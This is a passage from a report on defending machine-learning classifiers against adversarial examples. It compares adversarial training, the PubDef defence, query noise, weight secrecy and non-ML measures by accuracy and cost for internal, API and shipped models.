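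Hardened models are less accurate on harder tasks. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares training methods on ResNet-18, a small network. One method from 2020 reached 81.11% ordinary accuracy and 50.09% under attack on CIFAR-10, but only 54.10% and 25.16% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, *VanillaBench* (2026) reports 50% to 84% ordinary accuracy and 26% to 64% under attack, although it allowed changes only half as large. It also compared hardened models with ordinary ones of the same design and still found a substantial loss of accuracy, so architecture does not explain the gap.

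Adversarial training can reduce accuracy less on inputs other than images. Training the Gmail file-type classifier against ten-byte changes lowered its accuracy by about two points. A company therefore needs its own figure for z, since the usual image benchmarks may give one that is too high or too low.

### Training against public models

Standard adversarial training prepares a model for an attacker who has its weights. If the weights are secret, the defender could instead train the model on adversarial examples crafted on other models, and perhaps lose less accuracy. Ensemble adversarial training did this in 2017 by adding examples crafted on several fixed, already trained models to the training data. Attackers later found ways to make examples transfer better, partly to get past such defences.

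*PubDef* (2023) revived the idea with a narrower aim. It assumes an attacker who can download any public model for the task and run any known attack on it, but who cannot train a surrogate or send the target a long series of queries. The defender therefore faces a finite list of pairs of public model and attack.

The researchers first treated this as a game. They took four public models and trained four defended models, each on adversarial examples from a different public model. The attacker chooses a public model to generate examples, and the defender chooses a defended model at random, using the odds that best protect it. If both sides play optimally, the defender classifies 73.0% of the attacked photographs correctly. A single model trained on examples from all four public models did much better, classifying between 90.4% and 96.3% correctly, depending on which public model the attacker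 used.

Variety among the public models mattered more than their number. The models fell into four groups: ordinary models, two groups hardened against attacks under different measures of change, and models trained to cope with corrupted images. Leaving out the last group lowered accuracy under attack by 31.7 points. Adding more models from each group raised accuracy under attack by only about one point and lowered accuracy on unattacked images by about as much.

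They then tested *PubDef* against all 264 combinations of 24 public models and 11 attack methods. The table lists accuracy on unaltered photographs first, then accuracy against the combination that lowered it the most. The adversarially trained models had the same architecture as *PubDef*.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, ordinary / attacked | CIFAR-100, ordinary / attacked | ImageNet, ordinary / attacked |
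|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% / 0.0% | 81.5% / 0.0% | 80.4% / 0.0% |
| Best adversarial training | 85.3% / 68.8% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 63.0% / 36.2% |
| *PubDef* | 96.1% / 88.6% | 76.2% / 50.8% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

Adversarial training reduced ordinary accuracy by 11 to 17 points, and *PubDef* reduced it by 0.2 to 5.3. *PubDef* was trained on only three or four of the 264 combinations, so its robustness is not just memorisation of the attacks. Attacking several public models at once did slightly less damage than attacking the best single surrogate, but the tests covered only simple ways of combining the models.

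These accuracies can go straight into the cost calculation, with no need to estimate t or r. The next table assumes that 1% of inputs are attacks, that every attacker uses the most damaging combination, and that an ordinary error costs $1. It gives the cost of errors per million CIFAR-10 predictions:

| Cost of an adversarial error | No defence | Adversarial training | *PubDef* |
|---|---|---|---|
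| $1 | $47,000 | $149,000 | $40,000 |
| $10 | $137,000 | $177,000 | $50,000 |
| $100 | $1,037,000 | $458,000 | $153,000 |

At $10 per adversarial error, adversarial training costs more than having no defence, even though every attack on the undefended model succeeds. Its extra mistakes on the 99% of inputs that aren't attacked cost more than the attacks it stops would have. *PubDef* costs the least in every row because it loses so little accuracy on those inputs.

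*PubDef* also takes less time to train. If one pass through the data takes one unit of time under adversarial training, 50 passes take 50 units. *PubDef* takes 26 units, 16 to craft its examples and 10 to train. The company can reuse the examples, so retraining takes only 10 units.

An attacker who breaks *PubDef*'s assumptions gets through easily. One who has the model's weights can reduce its accuracy to zero with a many-step attack. An attacker could also train a private surrogate, and the Gmail tests suggest this could be a serious weakness when the target is small and easy to imitate. *PubDef*'s tests also leave out changes that fall outside the usual limit on each pixel, such as a cropped logo.

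Query attacks are a further problem, though adding random noise to each input helps. The researchers ran Square Attack on CIFAR-10 with and without a small amount of noise:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | After 100 queries | After 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| No defence, with noise | 92.0% | 71.0% | 53.2% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
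| Adversarial training, with noise | 85.2% | 80.7% | 76.5% |
| *PubDef* | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| *PubDef*, with noise | 92.6% | 81.4% | 75.6% |

Noise makes the scores unreliable, so the search often keeps changes that did not help. An attacker could repeat each query and average the answers, but would need many more queries.

### Whether secrecy is enough

A company that keeps its model's weights secret still needs other defences. In the first row of the *PubDef* results, the best attack from a public surrogate made the undefended models misclassify every photograph without using their weights. That is close to the worst case, since the public models were built for the same datasets and the attacker knew which combination would work best. But the vision-language attacks also succeeded on more than 60% of pictures with commercial models whose encoders nobody outside the companies has seen.

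Secrecy saves money, and the break-even model can estimate how much. Lowering t by ten points saves p × c_a × A × 0.1 per prediction, or $95,000 per million predictions if 1% of inputs are attacks and each adversarial error costs $100. In the deepfake study, white-box attacks nearly always succeeded, while the average surrogate succeeded 20% of the time or less, so secrecy would save about $760,000 per million predictions. In RAND's test of the small CIFAR-10 network, not knowing the model lowered the attacker's success rate by only about 14 points, so secrecy would save about $130,000. These estimates assume that attackers don't change their behaviour. If they can choose the best surrogate for each image, most of the saving in the deepfake case disappears.

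Hardening and secrecy work better together than either does alone. In the face-recognition tests, hardening lowered the attack's success from 62% to 50% when the attacker had the weights. When the attacker didn't have them, the same attack worked on roughly 28% of pairs against ordinary models (an average over seven models) and on 11% against the hardened one. A company that has paid for hardening therefore has more reason to keep the weights secret.

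Hiding the training data and architecture helps less than hiding the weights. RAND's attacker gained eight points from knowing both. Zhang and colleagues advise weighing the downsides of protecting such details against the effect on attacks. The downsides are small for a company that publishes nothing, but larger for one that would otherwise let outside researchers look for weaknesses.

### Spare models and shuffled pixels

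Zhang and colleagues tested two ways to limit the damage if secrecy fails. The first is to keep spare models. The defender splits the training data into several parts, trains an independent model on each, and puts one into service. If somebody steals its weights, the defender replaces it with a spare, so the stolen model is only an imperfect surrogate for the new one.

The drawback of shelving is that each model has less training data. Under attack from someone who knew nothing about the model, a single model trained on all the data was 18% accurate, while three models trained on a third of the data each were only 10% to 12% accurate. An attacker with the weights reduced the single model's accuracy to 8%. Shelving therefore gains two to four points after a theft and loses six to eight points otherwise. If the three models are typically 11% accurate, shelving is worthwhile only if the chance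 of theft is above 70% and the defender notices the theft at once. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend it only where a white-box attack is very likely.

Training the spare models on all the data would avoid the loss of accuracy but give little protection, because RAND's attacker did almost as well with the target's training data and architecture as it did with the target's weights.

The second idea was to shuffle each image's pixels in a secret order before passing the image to the model. Zhang and colleagues report that this made attacks much less effective, but give no figure for the improvement. Shuffling also caused a "20-percent decrease" in ordinary accuracy, from 73% to either 53%, if they mean percentage points, or about 58%, if they mean a relative decrease. Image networks rely on patterns among neighbouring pixels, which shuffling destroys. Even the smaller loss, of nearly 15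 points, would be too much in most rows of the break-even table.

### What each defence stops

A company's choice should start with the attack it expects, because each defence leaves some routes open:

| Defence | Attacks it hinders | Main cost | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the weights secret | White-box | Access control; the company cannot ship the model | Transfer and query attacks |
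| Withholding data and design | Transfer from close imitations | Less outside testing | Transfer from public models |
| Query limits and monitoring | Query attacks; training a surrogate on the answers | Inconvenience for heavy users | Inputs crafted entirely offline |
| Frequent retraining | Stolen weights; known adversarial examples | Computing, testing and occasional new errors | Attacks that transfer to the new version |
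| Combining sensors or records | Attacks that fool only one source | Equipment and careful software | Failures that several sources share |
| Human audit | Attacks a person can recognise, mostly after the event | Staff time | Rare or well-disguised attacks |
| Training against public models | Transfer from public models | 0.2 to 5.3 points of accuracy in *PubDef*'s tests | White-box attacks; private surrogates |
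| Adversarial training | White-box, transfer and query attacks within the budget | 11 to 17 points in the same tests, plus computing | Larger or different changes |

The cheaper defences often involve no machine learning. Raff and colleagues suggest asking for a credit card at sign-up, adding hand-written rules that are hard to get round, and checking whether customers' behaviour fits what the company knows about them. Their example is a translation customer who appears to live in France but sends text in many language pairs, none including French. A sign-up barrier works if getting past it costs the attacker more than fooling the model would.

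Such measures can also stop attacks that hardening a model would not. Raff and colleagues describe criminals who stole $77 million through a Chinese government tax office that used face recognition to approve invoices. The criminals passed the check by animating stolen photographs of other people, and hardening the model against small pixel changes would not have helped. Raff and colleagues propose having people register in person and receive a cryptographic key.

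Experts disagree about how practical it is to retrain a model against attacks. Zhang and colleagues think that updating a model against a specific attack is often trivial once the attack has been detected, and so that each attack works only until it is discovered. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) are more cautious in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on a workshop of security specialists. They warn that retraining to remove a weakness can be expensive or impossible, and can make the model worse on ordinary inputs. They expect companies to leave many known weaknesses in place and limit the harm instead. The two views are compatible if it is easy to block one known attack but hard to remove the underlying sensitivity it exploits.

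Speed of detection then matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a fix takes days to weeks and distributing a software update takes hours, but how long it takes to notice an attack depends on luck and spot checks. Suppose a service handles 10,000 inputs a day, 1% of them are attacks, and a third of these succeed. If each success costs $100, the service loses $3,300 a day. It loses $198,000 if the attacks go unnoticed for 60 days, compared with $16,500 if auditors find them after five.

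A second sensor can help even if it is mediocre. If a patch hides a vehicle from a camera 90% of the time and radar misses the vehicle 20% of the time, both miss it only 18% of the time, provided the failures are independent. The Uber accident showed that sensor failures may not be independent, so Zhang and colleagues prefer keeping a running record of each object to taking a simple vote among sensors.

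### An internal model

Outsiders cannot query a hospital's detector of improper access to patient records, and attacks might make up 0.01% of its inputs. Even if a third of attacks succeed and each success does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the hospital should give up no more than 0.31 points of accuracy to harden the detector. Adversarial training would probably reduce accuracy by far more.

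The hospital should first pay to control who can read the model, its outputs and its logs, because the most likely attacker already works there. It should then pay for independent records, such as appointment lists, that show whether a member of staff had a reason to open a file. It should also pay for a modest random audit to check whether 0.01% was a fair guess. Adversarial training can wait unless the audit finds a problem.

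If the hospital built the detector from a public model, an insider could craft an attack at home. The insider still could not test it without leaving a trace, so logging remains the better purchase.

### A public API

A company that offers image moderation through an API lets customers' software send images to its model and receive answers. It can keep the model's weights secret, but it has to answer queries from people it doesn't know. It should pay for query limits and monitoring first, return only the label when customers don't need scores, and make new accounts hard enough to get that attackers can't freely discard them.

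The *PubDef* measurements show how a query limit affects the choice of whether to add noise. Suppose again that 1% of inputs are attacks and that adversarial errors cost $10 each. If attackers can send 1,000 queries each, errors cost about $136,000 per million predictions with no defence and $98,000 with *PubDef* plus noise. If a limit holds attackers to 100 queries, *PubDef* is better without noise, at about $83,000 compared with $92,000 with it. An effective query limit can therefore let the company avoid the loss of accuracy that noise causes, though attackers with many accounts may get round the limit.

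Training against public models should come next, because it deals with attacks that are prepared in advance and never trigger the monitor. The company should include the public model it built its own from, and test the result with surrogates it did not use in training. Full adversarial training makes sense only if a successful attack costs far more than an ordinary mistake, as it might for a bank. Some of the budget should go to audits here too, because p is likely to change as attackers learn what works.

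### A model shipped to users

Antivirus software and phone apps give every customer a copy of the model. Once an attacker has extracted the weights, secrecy, query limits and *PubDef* do little, and neither does a secret scrambling key, because it has to ship with the software. Attacks on an undefended model then have a success rate t close to 100%, which makes hardening worth much more.

The 2023 RobustBench model by Xu and colleagues was 93.69% accurate on ordinary photographs and 63.89% accurate under white-box attack. With the same 1% of attacks and $10 per adversarial error, its errors would cost about $99,000 per million predictions, compared with $137,000 for an undefended model with 96.3% accuracy. But if the company could have shipped an undefended model with 99% accuracy, its errors would cost about $110,000, and the saving from hardening might not cover the extra training. At $100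 per adversarial error, the hardened model would be much cheaper than either undefended model.

The usual limit on how much an attacker may change an image may not describe what attackers do to a shipped product, so the company should first look for a defence suited to its own inputs. Raff and colleagues argue that such defences can be both stronger and cheaper than general ones, and give the example of a malware detector that counts only signs that a file is malicious and ignores signs that it is harmless. Adding harmless text to a malicious file then doesn't help the attacker. The detector loses some useful evidence and will probably raise more false alarms, but it blocks the method that worked against Cylance.

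The next priority is a fast way to update the product, since the Cylance attack still worked on the home edition seven weeks after publication. The company should also send doubtful or valuable cases to a second model on its own servers. That model needs to differ from the shipped one in design and training data, because otherwise the shipped model gives every customer a good surrogate for it.
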